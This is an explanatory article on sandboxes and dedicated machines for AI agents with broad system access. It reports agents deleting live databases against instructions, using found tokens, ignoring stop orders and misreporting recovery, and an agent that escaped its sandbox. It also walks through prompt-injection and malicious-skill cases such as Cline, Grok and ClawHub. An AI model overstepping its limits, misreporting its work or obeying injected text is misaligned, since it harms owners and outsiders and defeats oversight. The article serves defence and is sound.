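# Sandboxes and dedicated machines for AI agents with broad system access

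## What an agent with broad system access can do, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, choosing its own steps. Some agents have broad system access, meaning they have permission to run commands, change files, install software, use a web browser or act through their owner's accounts. Isolation means technically limiting what such an agent can reach, whatever it decides to do. A sandbox isolates the agent in software by enforcing limits on the programs that run inside it, while a dedicated machine isolates it in hardware because only the agent uses that computer. Some vendors also run a hosted cloud computer for each user, which is a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software) in the vendor's data centre.

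Sandboxes and dedicated machines exist because agents make mistakes and because strangers can steer them. How much isolation an agent needs depends on what it can do and on what has gone wrong so far.

### Three kinds of agent

The programmer Simon Willison defines an agent as a language model that runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses his wording. Products that fit this definition differ mostly in where they run and who looks after them.

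Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI run in a terminal, the text window in which programmers type commands. According to *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), they read and write files, run commands, fetch web pages, install third-party extensions, start other agents that work in parallel, and keep notes for the next session. Despite their name, they can do any job that consists of files and commands, such as processing a folder of invoices.

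Self-hosted assistants run on a computer the owner controls and are meant for everyday tasks rather than programming. The best known is OpenClaw, a free program that Peter Steinberger launched in 2025 under the name Clawdbot and briefly renamed Moltbot. Owners talk to it through WhatsApp, Telegram and similar apps (Infosecurity Magazine, *Hundreds of Malicious Crypto Trading Add-Ons Found in Moltbot/OpenClaw*, 2026). It can handle email, calendars, local files and web services, and it can wake itself on a schedule. It can also extend itself by changing its own code or installing skills, which are add-ons of instructions or code that give an agent a new ability. Pirch and colleagues report that more than 360,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub had starred the project by May 2026.

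Always-on personal agents run on the vendor's computers. OpenAI introduced Dots on September 29, 2026, each with its own cloud computer and browser, and each able to connect to more than 4,000 applications. Meta's Muse works from a dedicated virtual machine, and Google's Gemini Spark keeps working in Google's cloud when the user's own device is off, according to *Chatbots to always-on AI* (Shivam, 2026). This setup separates the agent from the user's laptop, but the agent still works with the real email and shopping accounts that the user connects.

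### One task, step by step

A self-employed designer might ask an agent on her laptop to find out which clients have not paid and to draft reminders. Her request goes first to the runtime, the ordinary program that surrounds the model. In the sequence Pirch and colleagues describe, the runtime combines the request with descriptions of the available tools and skills and notes from earlier sessions, then sends it all to the model as text. The model replies with text that the runtime can read as a command, such as one to list the files in the invoices folder. The runtime carries out the command, adds the result to the text so far and sends the longer text back. Next, the model may write a short script that opens every invoice and compares the amounts with a bank statement. The runtime runs the script, adds its output to the text and repeats this cycle until the model signals that it has finished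 or the runtime reaches its limit on steps.

Starting the script is the step that matters for security. An operating system runs every program under a user account, and a program that starts another passes on its account unless somebody has arranged otherwise. The designer logged in as herself, so the runtime and the script both run under her account. When the script tries to open a file, the operating system checks whether she may open it, regardless of what she asked the agent to do. The script can therefore open the invoices, but also her tax returns, her contracts, her clients' unpublished work and many of the files in which programs store logins.

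An agent that the designer starts runs with her permissions, which cover nearly everything on the laptop that she would mind losing. Li and colleagues describe this as running "at ring 0", the processor's most privileged level. Taken literally, that overstates the agent's access, because ring 0 belongs to the kernel, the core of the operating system.

They argue more broadly that agents acquired the functions of an operating system in about three years without the protections that operating systems took five decades to build. They took 116 mechanisms from standard textbooks and looked for the counterpart of each in today's agents. Eleven carried over with essentially the same guarantees and 65 were missing, mostly protections such as limits on resources or a log that the logged program cannot edit. Most of these findings rest on documentation and reasoning, but the team tested 25 of the mechanisms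 on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In one test that applies directly to the designer's laptop, the agent's file-writing tool refused to write to a forbidden place, but the same write succeeded as a shell command. This happened because the check was part of that one tool, while the process as a whole kept the user's full rights.

Online accounts work similarly. A program usually identifies itself to a service with a token, a string of characters that stands in for a password. Anyone who presents a valid token gets the access it permits, and the service cannot tell the owner from a script that found the token in a file.

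### Four sources of harm

An agent can do damage simply by making a mistake. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who founded the software community SaaStr, was trying out a coding agent from the company Replit when it deleted a live database holding data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that this happened during a freeze on all changes, and against explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. The agent then told Lemkin that restoring the old state would not work, but he tried anyway and recovered the data by hand. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. Much of the coverage focused on the agent's confession that it had "panicked", which is weak evidence of the cause because the same agent had just been wrong about the recovery. Masad's remedy is more informative because it changes what the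 agent can reach. Replit began to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

In prompt injection, an outsider hides instructions in content that the agent reads, and the agent may follow them as if they came from its owner. The model receives the owner's request and the text of a web page through the same channel and has no reliable way to tell them apart. The designer's agent could encounter these instructions in an email from a supposed client or in a PDF with white text on a white background.

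The case of Cline, a coding assistant, shows how one line of text can lead to a compromised software release. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how Cline's maintainers set up an AI agent with broad privileges in December 2025 to sort the problem reports that anyone may file on the project's GitHub page. Khan, a security researcher, found that an attacker with only a GitHub account could use the agent to reach the automated jobs that publish new versions and steal the tokens those jobs use. He published his findings on February 9, 2026, after getting no response to his private reports. Eight days later, somebody used a stolen token to release an altered version of Cline. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) traces the break-in to a problem report with an injected prompt in its title.

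For eight hours, everyone who installed or updated Cline's command-line program also got OpenClaw without asking for it. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads. Cline's team revoked the token and released a clean version the same day, according to VPN Central's *Cline CLI npm Package Hijacked for 8 Hours* (2026). The damage was mild because the attacker chose to install a program that GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Cline package* classes as non-malicious, not because of Cline's defences. The attacker could have installed a password stealer the same way.

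Other victims have lost money. In spring 2026 an attacker posted a message in Morse code on X. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, decoded it and repeated it publicly as a payment order. A second agent, Bankrbot, then transferred tokens worth an estimated $150,000 to $200,000 (OECD, *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, 2026). About 80% was returned, and the rest was in dispute when BeInCrypto published *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

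*Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google scanned archived copies of the public web and found 32% more malicious prompt injections in February 2026 than in November 2025. Some were instructions to delete all files on the user's machine. The security company Forcepoint found one that contained the complete details of a PayPal payment and instructions for making it. Neither company saw evidence of sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

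The text can also come from a legitimate company. In December 2026 Alibaba Cloud acknowledged that its command-line tool had returned error messages containing instructions for AI agents. According to The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026), the messages asked for the user's login name and internet address, the agent's task and the instructions it was working under. The company described this as a measure against automated abuse and promised to stop. The developer who reported it did not send this information, and there is no sign that any agent did. Avoiding dubious websites would not have helped him, because the request came from a supplier he was paying, over a properly authenticated connection.

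A malicious skill gets onto a system when someone installs it. ClawHub, OpenClaw's public marketplace, let anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old upload a skill. Koi Security audited 2,857 skills there and found 341 malicious ones, about 12%. Of those, 335 led to Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords and keys from Macs. The Hacker News' *Researchers Find 341 Malicious ClawHub Skills Stealing Data from OpenClaw Users* (2026) describes professional-looking skills that trick users through a prerequisites section, which asks them to download a file or paste a line into the terminal. Other skills hid a back door inside code that otherwise worked as advertised.

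The attackers here stole browser passwords, the keys to cryptocurrency wallets and the credentials that programmers use to log in to servers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that one uploader's skills were downloaded almost 7,000 times, though not every download necessarily led to a theft. Backups don't help with a stolen password, which the owner can only hope to change before the thief uses it, and stolen cryptocurrency usually cannot be recovered. The method has since spread beyond OpenClaw. In late November 2026, Gizchina's *Fake Claude Code Plugins Are Stealing Passwords and GitHub Credentials* reported the same kind of theft from Claude Code users.

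Microsoft treats injected instructions and malicious skills as two separate supply chains. This distinction is useful for choosing defences, because refusing to install skills keeps out malicious skills but doesn't stop instructions injected into an email that the agent has to read to do its work.

An agent can also exceed its limits while pursuing its task, with no attacker involved and even if it understands what its owner wants. When it meets an obstacle, it gets around it by means that nobody gave it for that purpose. Something close to this happened in April 2026 at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings. A coding agent working on an unrelated task found a token on the user's machine and used it to delete the volume that held the company's live database. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives the version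 of events from Railway, the company that hosted the data. The token was of the broadest type that Railway issues, valid for everything in the customer's account. Railway's dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the older interface that the agent called deleted the volume immediately.

OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) records a 30-hour outage. The founder at first believed three months of reservations were lost, because the newest backup he could find was three months old. Railway then restored the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware (2026).

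The OECD's entry fairly treats this case as a mistake, describing it as a misinterpreted task. It differs from the Replit case in one practical respect. A clearer task description might have prevented the misunderstanding, but the agent would still have been able to find and use a master key.

### Two older ideas

In 1975, Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which every program and every user should operate with only the rights the job requires. An accident or a break-in can then damage only what those rights cover.

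It is hard to limit an agent to the permissions it needs, because those change with each request. The maker of a phone app knows what the app is for and can declare its permissions once, but an agent has no fixed purpose. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent told to post a comment on one numbered entry in a project tracker. The agent needs to open that page and write in the comment box, and it needs nothing else in the account. If the user then asks for a summary of the same entry, the agent should lose permission to write. Users don't set permissions by hand for every request, and automatic methods for doing so are still a research problem. In practice, people grant access more coarsely, by type of work, such as one folder for invoicing.

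In 1973, Butler Lampson named the confinement problem, which is how to make sure that a program working on your data doesn't pass any of it to anyone else. Lampson pointed out that a program can leak data through channels that nobody built for communication, for instance by varying how heavily it loads the machine. An agent can usually leak data more directly. If it is allowed to read the designer's client list and open any web page, it can put the list into the address of a page it requests. Li and colleagues regard the sandboxing of agents as the same problem in a new setting.

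### An instruction and an enforced rule

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, connected an OpenClaw agent to her email. She told it to suggest what to archive or delete, but not to act without her approval. The Replit agent had a similar instruction. This worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the runtime had to compact the conversation, replacing earlier text with a shorter version to fit the model's limit. Compaction removed the instruction. Posts reproduced in Willison (2026) show her ordering the agent to stop three times in three minutes while it kept issuing delete commands. She finally ran to the Mac mini that hosted it. TechBriefly (2026) reports that more than 200 emails were deleted, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete them, so the extent of the loss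 is uncertain.

Her instruction was part of the text the model was processing. It affected the model's output only while it remained there, and no other part of the system enforced it. If an agent's access token instead allows it to read mail but not delete it, the mail server will reject every delete command, even if the model has lost the rule from its context, misinterpreted it or been influenced by a stranger's email.

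Li and colleagues compare prompt rules and sandboxes using three old criteria for a security mechanism: nobody can get around it, the thing it controls cannot alter it, and it is simple enough to check. They judge that rules in the prompt fail all three and that a sandbox enforced by its host, the computer and operating system it runs on, meets all three. Training a model to ignore injected instructions helps, but it gives a different kind of assurance. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a guard makes the right decision 99% of the time, an attacker can keep trying to find the other 1%.

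Enforcement outside the model still has to cover every route to an action. The file tool that refused a write was outside the model too, but the shell allowed the same write. The Insider's *Хакер похитил $200 тысяч в криптовалюте, спрятав команду для ИИ-бота Grok* reports that Bankrbot once blocked commands from Grok's replies, but its developers failed to carry the block over into the newest version.

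### Approval prompts and isolation

An approval prompt is a request for the user's permission before the agent takes an action. Software has to produce the prompt and hold the action back until the user answers. Yue's "confirm before acting" was a sentence in a chat, and although it looked like such a safeguard, no software was holding back the delete commands.

How well a genuine approval prompt works depends on who answers it. If the designer's agent asks to run a forty-line script, she will probably click yes, because she does not read code and the invoices are due today. Even an attentive user can approve the wrong thing. The ClawHub thefts relied on such mistakes, since many victims pasted the harmful command into the terminal themselves.

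Isolation protects the designer's other files without requiring her to review the script. If the script runs in a sandbox that contains only the invoices folder, it cannot open her tax returns, whatever it was written to do. But isolation does not separate good actions from bad ones inside the boundary. A sandbox that lets the agent send email will let it send a rude reminder to a client who paid last week. The designer would catch that if an approval prompt showed her the finished email, because she is good at judging reminders.

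Approval prompts work for a few consequential steps that the user can understand. For example, Google has Gemini Spark ask before it spends money or sends email, as Shivam notes. Isolation has to cover the hundreds of small steps in between, which no one will review individually.

### Useful and dangerous for the same reason

Any permission that can be abused by an attacker or misused by mistake was granted to get work done. Forcepoint's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, rate a browser assistant that can only summarise pages as low-risk, and one that can send emails, run commands or make payments as a high-impact target. People want agents for those same abilities. Microsoft advises against running OpenClaw on an ordinary work or personal computer, and its reasoning starts with the features that made the program popular: it reads text from anywhere, installs new abilities and acts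 with stored credentials.

An agent that can read only copies of the designer's invoices can tell her who owes what. If it can also read her bank statements directly, she no longer has to export them, but a leak would then expose her income. Access to her mailbox would let it send payment reminders and see the replies, but the mailbox also receives password-reset links for most of her other accounts, and any stranger can send email to it.

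## Deciding what the agent may reach and whether to run it

Besides help with late payers, the designer wants an agent to collect invoices from her email once a month, both those she sent to clients and those her suppliers sent to her. It would run scripts to add them up and match them against her bank statement. Then it would fill in web forms to record each supplier invoice with her accounting service and to submit invoices to one large client that accepts them only through its own purchasing website. She works alone on one laptop and can't watch the agent all day.

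The owner should decide what the agent may reach before installing it, because default settings often allow broad access. According to *Case Study* (2026), by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), OpenClaw can open even the files where it stores its own tokens unless the owner turns on sandboxing.

### An inventory before installation

The inventory consists of four lists:

1. What the agent could read, such as files, mailboxes, calendars, saved passwords and websites where the browser is already logged in. This list should show everything the computer or the online account would permit, even if the task needs far less.
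2. What untrusted content the agent will take in, meaning anything that somebody other than the owner can write. Emails, attachments, web pages, chat messages and skills all belong here.
3. What the agent could change or send, from deleting a file to submitting a form or paying a bill.
4. What persists between runs, such as the agent's notes, scheduled tasks, installed skills, changed settings and stored tokens.

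Anything the agent reads normally also goes to the company that runs the model. IMDA warns that OpenClaw may send files and emails to an outside model without the owner realising it. A sandbox doesn't prevent this, because the agent has to send text to its model at every step. If the designer has promised a client to keep an unreleased logo confidential, she has to assume the model's provider would see it too, unless she runs a model on her own hardware.

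Mail from people the agent's owner knows is still untrusted content. A thief may have taken over a supplier's account, and a forged invoice can look like a real one. Chat channels need the same care. IMDA notes that once OpenClaw is connected to a shared Slack channel, it may accept instructions from anyone there.

Some actions on the third list are more serious than others. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends rating each action by its likelihood, its likely impact and whether anyone can undo it. The designer can fix a duplicate invoice with a phone call, but if the agent changes the bank details on the client's website, her next payment may go to a stranger. The agencies also want the operator, not the agent, to decide which actions need human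 approval. Otherwise an injected instruction could lead the agent to decide that no approval was needed.

An attack that persists in an agent's memory is easy to overlook because nothing appears to go wrong when it is planted. IMDA describes an attack in which one message contains advice to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing financial reports, and another contains advice to export any such collection to an external backup. Both look reasonable, and the agent stores them in its memory. When the owner later asks for a financial report, the agent follows both notes and sends her data to the attacker. Restarting the agent doesn't help, because the notes remain stored.

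The inventory also goes out of date. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe an invented company that gives a procurement agent broad access to email, contracts and financial systems and reviews those permissions only at launch. An attacker compromises a minor tool connected to the agent and gains the agent's power to change contracts and approve payments. The designer's agent could gain similarly broad access as she adds one convenient connection at a time, so she should update the lists whenever she adds an account or a skill. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence assistants agents* also recommends keeping an inventory of enabled plugins and connectors.

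### Microsoft's advice of February 2026

A company can inspect an ordinary program before installing it and expect it to keep running the same code, but an agent such as OpenClaw takes in new instructions and skills while it runs. Microsoft therefore places the security boundary around the environment where the agent runs, and divides that boundary into three parts. Identity covers the tokens the agent uses. Execution covers the tools it can use to change things, such as the shell or a messaging account. Persistence covers the ways a change can last from one run to the next.

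Microsoft describes a hypothetical attack in which an attacker publishes a malicious skill on ClawHub, and a user or the agent itself installs it. The skill reads the agent's stored tokens and edits the files that guide the agent's later runs. The attacker then uses the tokens to access the owner's online services through their normal interfaces, where the activity looks like the agent's usual work. Finally, the attacker adds a scheduled task or grants a new permission. Deleting the skill at that point doesn't revoke the stolen tokens or remove the new task or permission.

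Microsoft therefore classes OpenClaw as "untrusted code execution with persistent credentials", which explains its advice to keep the program off everyday computers. For those who still need to try OpenClaw, Microsoft sets five minimum conditions:

- Run it only in a dedicated virtual machine or on a separate physical device that nobody uses for daily work.
- Create accounts, tokens and data solely for the agent, and keep sensitive data away from it.
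- Regularly check its saved instructions for unexpected rules or newly trusted sources.
- Back up its state so that a rebuild is quick.
- Reinstall it regularly, and at once if it behaves strangely.

For most environments, Microsoft adds, the right decision may be not to deploy it at all.

Microsoft sells products for many of the controls it later recommends, but none of the five conditions depends on buying them. The conditions are harder to meet when the agent does real work, because Microsoft wrote them for organisations evaluating OpenClaw, and an evaluation can use made-up data. The designer could test an agent on twelve invented invoices, but it would need her real ones to do her accounts.

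### Where government advice differs

Microsoft's advice is mostly about where to run the agent, while the Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners put more weight on which tasks to give it. They tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to grant broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. Under that rule, moving an agent to a separate computer wouldn't make a sensitive task acceptable.

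Governments also disagree with Microsoft, and with each other, about how much separation an agent needs. Chinese guidelines from March 2026 let ordinary users install OpenClaw on dedicated devices, in virtual machines or in containers, according to CGTN (2026). Microsoft's minimum conditions don't include containers, which are sandboxes that share the host's kernel. IMDA recommends a dedicated device or a separate cloud instance, and warns that containers or virtual machines alone may not isolate the agent enough.

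IMDA explains that warning by noting that containers share the host's kernel and that programs can escape from them. This is a good reason to distrust containers, but a virtual machine has its own kernel, and the cloud instance IMDA recommends is usually a virtual machine too. The warning makes more sense alongside the extra safeguards IMDA asks for, including limits on outbound traffic (network connections leaving the agent's environment), separate identities and logs. Even a very strong virtual machine needs those, because it doesn't protect an email account the agent is logged in to.

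The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Advisory on Cybersecurity Risks of OpenClaw* (2026) has a shorter list for individuals. It advises them to keep OpenClaw off devices that hold sensitive data, run it under an account with few privileges, and require human approval for irreversible steps. It recommends dedicated credentials only for organisations, whereas Microsoft includes them in its minimum. Microsoft's version is better for the designer too, since opening a second account for the agent is usually easy.

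The same advisory tells individuals to keep financial records out of OpenClaw's reach, and IMDA tells them not to use it for financial transactions. Taken literally, the Singapore advice rules out the designer's whole job, because invoices are financial records. China Daily's *Guidelines released to curb OpenClaw security risks* reports that the Chinese guidelines also rule out storing or processing sensitive personal data in OpenClaw's environment.

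Part of the reason is OpenClaw itself. IMDA cites a database that listed more than 400 known vulnerabilities in OpenClaw by late April 2026, over ten of them critical. She would expose much less by running a coding agent for an hour in a sandbox that contains only copies of invoices. That still carries risk, so she should do it only if she could accept those copies becoming public.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on AI agents in general in August 2026. According to Professional Security's *NCSC, comments on agentic AI*, the advice recommends always running agents in a "robust sandbox" that controls what they can communicate with, both locally and over a network. A sandbox can control one of these kinds of access well and the other poorly.

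### Two boundaries

*SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), which describes a sandbox for coding agents on Macs, names a boundary for each of these two jobs. The south boundary lies between the sandbox and its host, and controls there protect the host's programs and files from the agent. The north boundary lies between the sandbox and every other machine, whether on the internet or the local network. Controls there keep the sandbox's data from leaking and protect outsiders from anything the agent might send them or do to them.

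Prasakis assumes that the agent is hostile and has full control inside the sandbox. The defence is the same whether the cause is a prompt injection or the model's own error. This assumption is useful because the designer can limit what an agent could damage without predicting how it might go wrong.

Summer Yue's runaway email agent shows that protecting the host can still leave the north boundary open. The agent would still have had a working login to her online mailbox, no matter how carefully she had isolated the Mac mini it ran on.

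Agents can also harm outsiders in this way. CIR Magazine's *NCSC* reports that in a British government-backed assessment in July 2026, researchers found 19 instances across 10 test runs in which agents took actions involving real people or organisations. The most serious was a failed supply-chain attack, an attempt to compromise software that others rely on, against an open-source project. The researchers found no real-world harm. ICAEW's *Cyber roundup new AI agent risks and how to address them* notes that, according to the incident report, human review and good security practice helped limit the damage. A sandbox that protected only the researchers' own computers would have left the open-source project exposed.

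Prasakis's own sandbox, SideKernel, has the reverse problem. A switch blocks all outbound traffic except the connection to the model, but SideKernel automatically shares the folder in which the user starts it. Prasakis openly accepts the risk that the agent may read, edit or destroy anything there. If the designer started it in the folder that holds all her work, the agent could delete everything, even with the switch on. Google's scan of the public web found injected instructions to delete files, and the same instruction could be in an invoice she had already downloaded.

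Controls at a boundary can fail. Prasakis cites an OpenAI agent that found and exploited a chain of vulnerabilities, escaped its sandbox and the local network, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Someone processing invoices is more likely to leave a boundary open by accident than to face an escape like this.

### The designer's inventory

The designer can now mark each item on her lists. "Give" means the agent may use it freely. "Copy" means the agent gets a duplicate and cannot touch the original. "Limit" means the agent gets the original, but software restricts what the agent can do with it. "Withhold" means the agent gets no access. The workspace in the table is the folder that holds the agent's working files.

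| List | Item | Mark | What she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads | Main mailbox | Withhold | Keeps the agent logged out, since the mailbox also receives password-reset links |
| Reads | Invoice emails and attachments | Copy | Sets a mail rule that gathers them in one mail folder, and exports that folder once a month |
| Reads | Bank statement | Copy | Exports one month and removes the account number |
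| Reads | Tax returns, contracts, clients' unpublished work | Withhold | Keeps them outside the workspace |
| Reads | Her own browser, with saved passwords | Withhold | Uses a fresh browser profile for any web task |
| Takes in | Text inside invoices | Limit | Has the agent read it only in a session that cannot reach the web or send email |
| Takes in | Web pages | Limit | Permits only the sites that hold the forms |
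| Takes in | Skills from public marketplaces | Withhold | Installs none |
| Changes or sends | Scripts | Give | Lets the agent write and run them inside the sandbox |
| Changes or sends | Entries in the accounting service | Limit | Gives the agent a login that can only create drafts |
| Changes or sends | Client's purchasing website | Limit | Requires her approval before each submission |
| Changes or sends | Emails to clients | Withhold | Has the agent write drafts to a file, and sends them herself |
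| Changes or sends | Payments and bank details | Withhold | Enters them herself |
| Persists | Finished spreadsheets | Give | Checks them and moves them out of the workspace |
| Persists | The agent's notes | Limit | Reads them before the next run, or deletes them |
| Persists | Scheduled tasks | Withhold | Starts every run herself |

The two limits on web forms work only if something other than the agent enforces them. An agent that can fill in a form can usually submit it too, and just telling it to wait would repeat Yue's mistake. The accounting service might offer a login that can create drafts but not approve them, or the agent's software might hold each submission until the designer agrees. If neither is available, she should change the mark to "withhold" and copy the figures into the form herself.

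The marks also divide the work into two sessions. In one, the agent reads the invoices and the bank statement and produces a table of dates, invoice numbers and amounts. It handles private data and text from strangers, but connects only to the model. In the other, an agent with access to the form sites receives only that table. This follows IMDA's advice to use several agents with narrow roles instead of one all-powerful agent. Mishcon de Reya's *The hidden dangers of agentic AI deployments* similarly advises against letting an agent work autonomously if it needs a full set of risky capabilities in one session.

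Splitting the job helps only if the designer controls what passes between the sessions. An instruction injected into an invoice could end up in the table's "notes" column and reach the agent that fills in the forms, so she should keep free text out of the table and check the numbers before passing the table on. A forged invoice with a plausible amount would still get through, so she has to recognise the supplier and the purchase herself.

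### Choosing between no agent, a narrower tool, a sandbox and a separate computer

In a May 2026 post, which New Business reprinted, the NCSC asks organisations to consider whether they need AI at all, or could simplify, remove or automate the process in a lower-risk way. For example, the designer wanted an agent to collect her invoices, but a mail rule in her email program can gather them without giving a model access to her mailbox. When the steps and inputs are the same every month, conventional software is the better choice because it doesn't take instructions from the text it processes.

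A narrower tool is enough if the job requires reading and judgement but no action. She could upload the copied invoices to a chatbot, with web access and connected accounts switched off, and ask for a table. An injected instruction could still put errors in the table, which she can check against the invoices, but it could not delete her files or send anything to her clients.

A sandbox on her own laptop is worthwhile when the agent has to run commands or scripts, everything it needs fits in a folder of copies, and it needs few or no connections other than the one to the model. Her invoice-matching session meets these conditions. How strong the sandbox should be depends on what else is on the laptop.

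She should use a separate computer, physical or virtual, if the agent stays on when she's away, takes messages from outside, installs skills or keeps tokens between runs. An OpenClaw assistant can do all of these. Moving the agent protects the files on her laptop but doesn't change its access to her online accounts. If she connects her main mailbox, the agent has access to the most dangerous item in her inventory even from a separate computer.

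She shouldn't run the agent if the task requires something she has marked "withhold", such as the power to make payments. She also shouldn't run it if a single wrong action would be irreversible and no software can hold that action for her approval, or if the data belongs to a client who hasn't agreed to share it with the model's provider. For the remaining cases, she can use the NCSC's test, under which an agent isn't ready for deployment if its operator cannot "understand, monitor or contain" its actions.

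The client's purchasing website may well fail these tests. If its only login can also change the bank account where the client pays the designer, and the agent's software can't hold a change until she approves it, submitting one bad form could send a month's income to the wrong account. She should enter that invoice by hand.

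## Choosing a sandbox: process restrictions, containers and virtual machines

The designer's invoice-matching session needs an agent that can run scripts on a folder of copies and connects only to its model. Several types of sandbox could contain this session on her laptop. They differ in which software stops scripts from accessing anything outside the folder and in how much of the agent they enclose.

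Suppose an injected instruction in an invoice leads the agent to write a script that tries to open the designer's latest tax return in her Documents folder. The script cannot read the disk directly. It has to ask the kernel to open the file, through a request called a system call. Without a sandbox, the kernel opens the file because the script runs under the designer's account, but a sandbox changes what happens to the call.

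### Restrictions on a process

The lightest sandboxes run the script on the same operating system as everything else, but the kernel applies extra rules to it. macOS has a built-in sandbox of this kind called Seatbelt. Whoever starts the script attaches a profile listing what the process may do, and the kernel checks each call against the profile. If the profile excludes the Documents folder, a call to open a file there fails with a permission error, even though the designer owns the file. Any program the script starts inherits the profile.

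Linux has two common equivalents. Bubblewrap is a small program that builds a file tree from the folders the user lists. It does this with namespaces, a kernel feature that gives a process its own view of the system. If Documents isn't on the list, the kernel reports that the tax return doesn't exist. Landlock, part of the Linux kernel, works more like Seatbelt. A program declares which folders it needs, and the kernel then refuses calls outside that set. Neither the program nor anything it starts can undo this restriction.

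The host's kernel enforces the limit in all of these cases, so a kernel flaw that the script can reach could defeat the limit. The script can reach a lot of kernel code because it uses the same large kernel as the rest of the laptop. A filter on system calls, known on Linux as seccomp, reduces this exposure by blocking calls the script doesn't need.

The sandbox's rules can also be wrong, which is the more likely problem for the designer. Claude Code's built-in sandbox uses Seatbelt on Macs and bubblewrap on Linux. According to Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool*, commands can by default write only inside the folder where the agent is working, but they can read nearly the entire computer, including the usual locations of login keys. The script could therefore read the tax return but not change it. To stop it from reading the return, the designer would have to add one rule that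 blocks reading anywhere in her home folder and another that still allows reading in the invoices folder.

### Containers

A container also gives the script its own view of files and processes, and it comes with its own set of installed software. The agent can add packages or break things inside it without affecting the host's programs. On Linux, a program called a container runtime sets up this view with namespaces, as bubblewrap does, and then starts the script inside it. When the script tries to open the tax return, the host's kernel looks for the path in the container's file tree and finds nothing.

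That makes a container tidier than a restricted process, but not necessarily much stronger. The host's kernel still handles every system call, so both the kernel and the container runtime have to be free of exploitable flaws. Container software usually blocks some system calls and removes some administrator powers by default, but a single option, "privileged" mode, turns most of these protections off. And if the designer shares her whole home folder with the container to save time, the agent can open the tax return stored there.

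Linux containers need a Linux kernel, which macOS and Windows don't have, so container software on a Mac or Windows laptop runs a Linux virtual machine in the background. The containers share the virtual machine's kernel rather than the laptop's. This adds a real barrier between the containers and the laptop, although the virtual machine often has access to many of the user's folders for convenience.

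### A kernel in user space

gVisor, a sandbox that Google develops, puts a second kernel between the script and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, is a program that runs in user space, where applications run without the host kernel's privileges. gVisor intercepts the script's call to open the tax return and passes it to the Sentry, which looks in the sandbox's own file tree and returns an error. The script's call never reaches the host's kernel.

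The Sentry still needs the host's kernel for some of its own work. Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, found that its filter allows 84 of the more than 400 system calls that the Linux kernel offers. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the Sentry would therefore usually also need a flaw in the part of the host's kernel that those 84 calls reach, or a badly configured folder, to get at the tax return.

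gVisor's main drawback is compatibility. The Sentry reimplements only part of Linux, so programs fail if they depend on a missing feature such as io_uring, a fast method of reading and writing data. gVisor also runs only on Linux, so the designer would have to run it inside a virtual machine on a Mac or Windows laptop.

### MicroVMs and full virtual machines

A virtual machine has its own kernel, called the guest kernel, which handles the script's call without passing it to the host's kernel. The guest kernel searches a virtual disk that holds an operating system and the copied invoices, but no tax return. Even a script that took over the guest kernel would find nothing more on that disk. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, uses processor features to keep the guest's memory separate from the host's.

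The guest still needs disks and a network, so it sends requests to virtual devices, and a program on the host carries them out. The separation holds if the hypervisor, the code behind those devices and the processor have no exploitable flaws. The hypervisor and device code together are far smaller than an operating system kernel. A microVM needs even less code because it has only a few simple devices, which also helps it start fast and use little memory. Firecracker, which Amazon developed, is the best-known program for running microVMs.

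A full virtual machine adds a screen, sound, USB ports and often a shared clipboard. Each means more code to trust and another possible route for data, but the machine can also run Windows or a graphical desktop. Anthropic describes a dedicated virtual machine as the strongest separation available for Claude Code.

A virtual machine does not protect anything its owner shares with it. If the designer shares her Documents folder, the guest kernel can request the tax return in it and the host will supply it, even when every part of the system is working correctly. The same applies to network connections and to any account logged in inside the machine.

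### How much of the agent is inside

An agent can also open files without running a script. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only the shell commands that the agent runs and the programs those commands start. The built-in tools for reading and editing files run directly on the host, as do hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) and MCP servers (add-on programs that connect the agent to other services or data).

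The designer might therefore block the Documents folder in the sandbox's settings and still expose the tax return, because the model could open it with the file-reading tool instead of writing a script. Claude Code's permission rules control that tool, and the sandbox does not. Li and colleagues' test showed the opposite gap, with the file tool restricted but not the shell. Claude Code copies its file permission rules into the sandbox's configuration, so a rule that denies reading Documents covers both the file tool and the shell. A hook or an MCP server could still open the folder.

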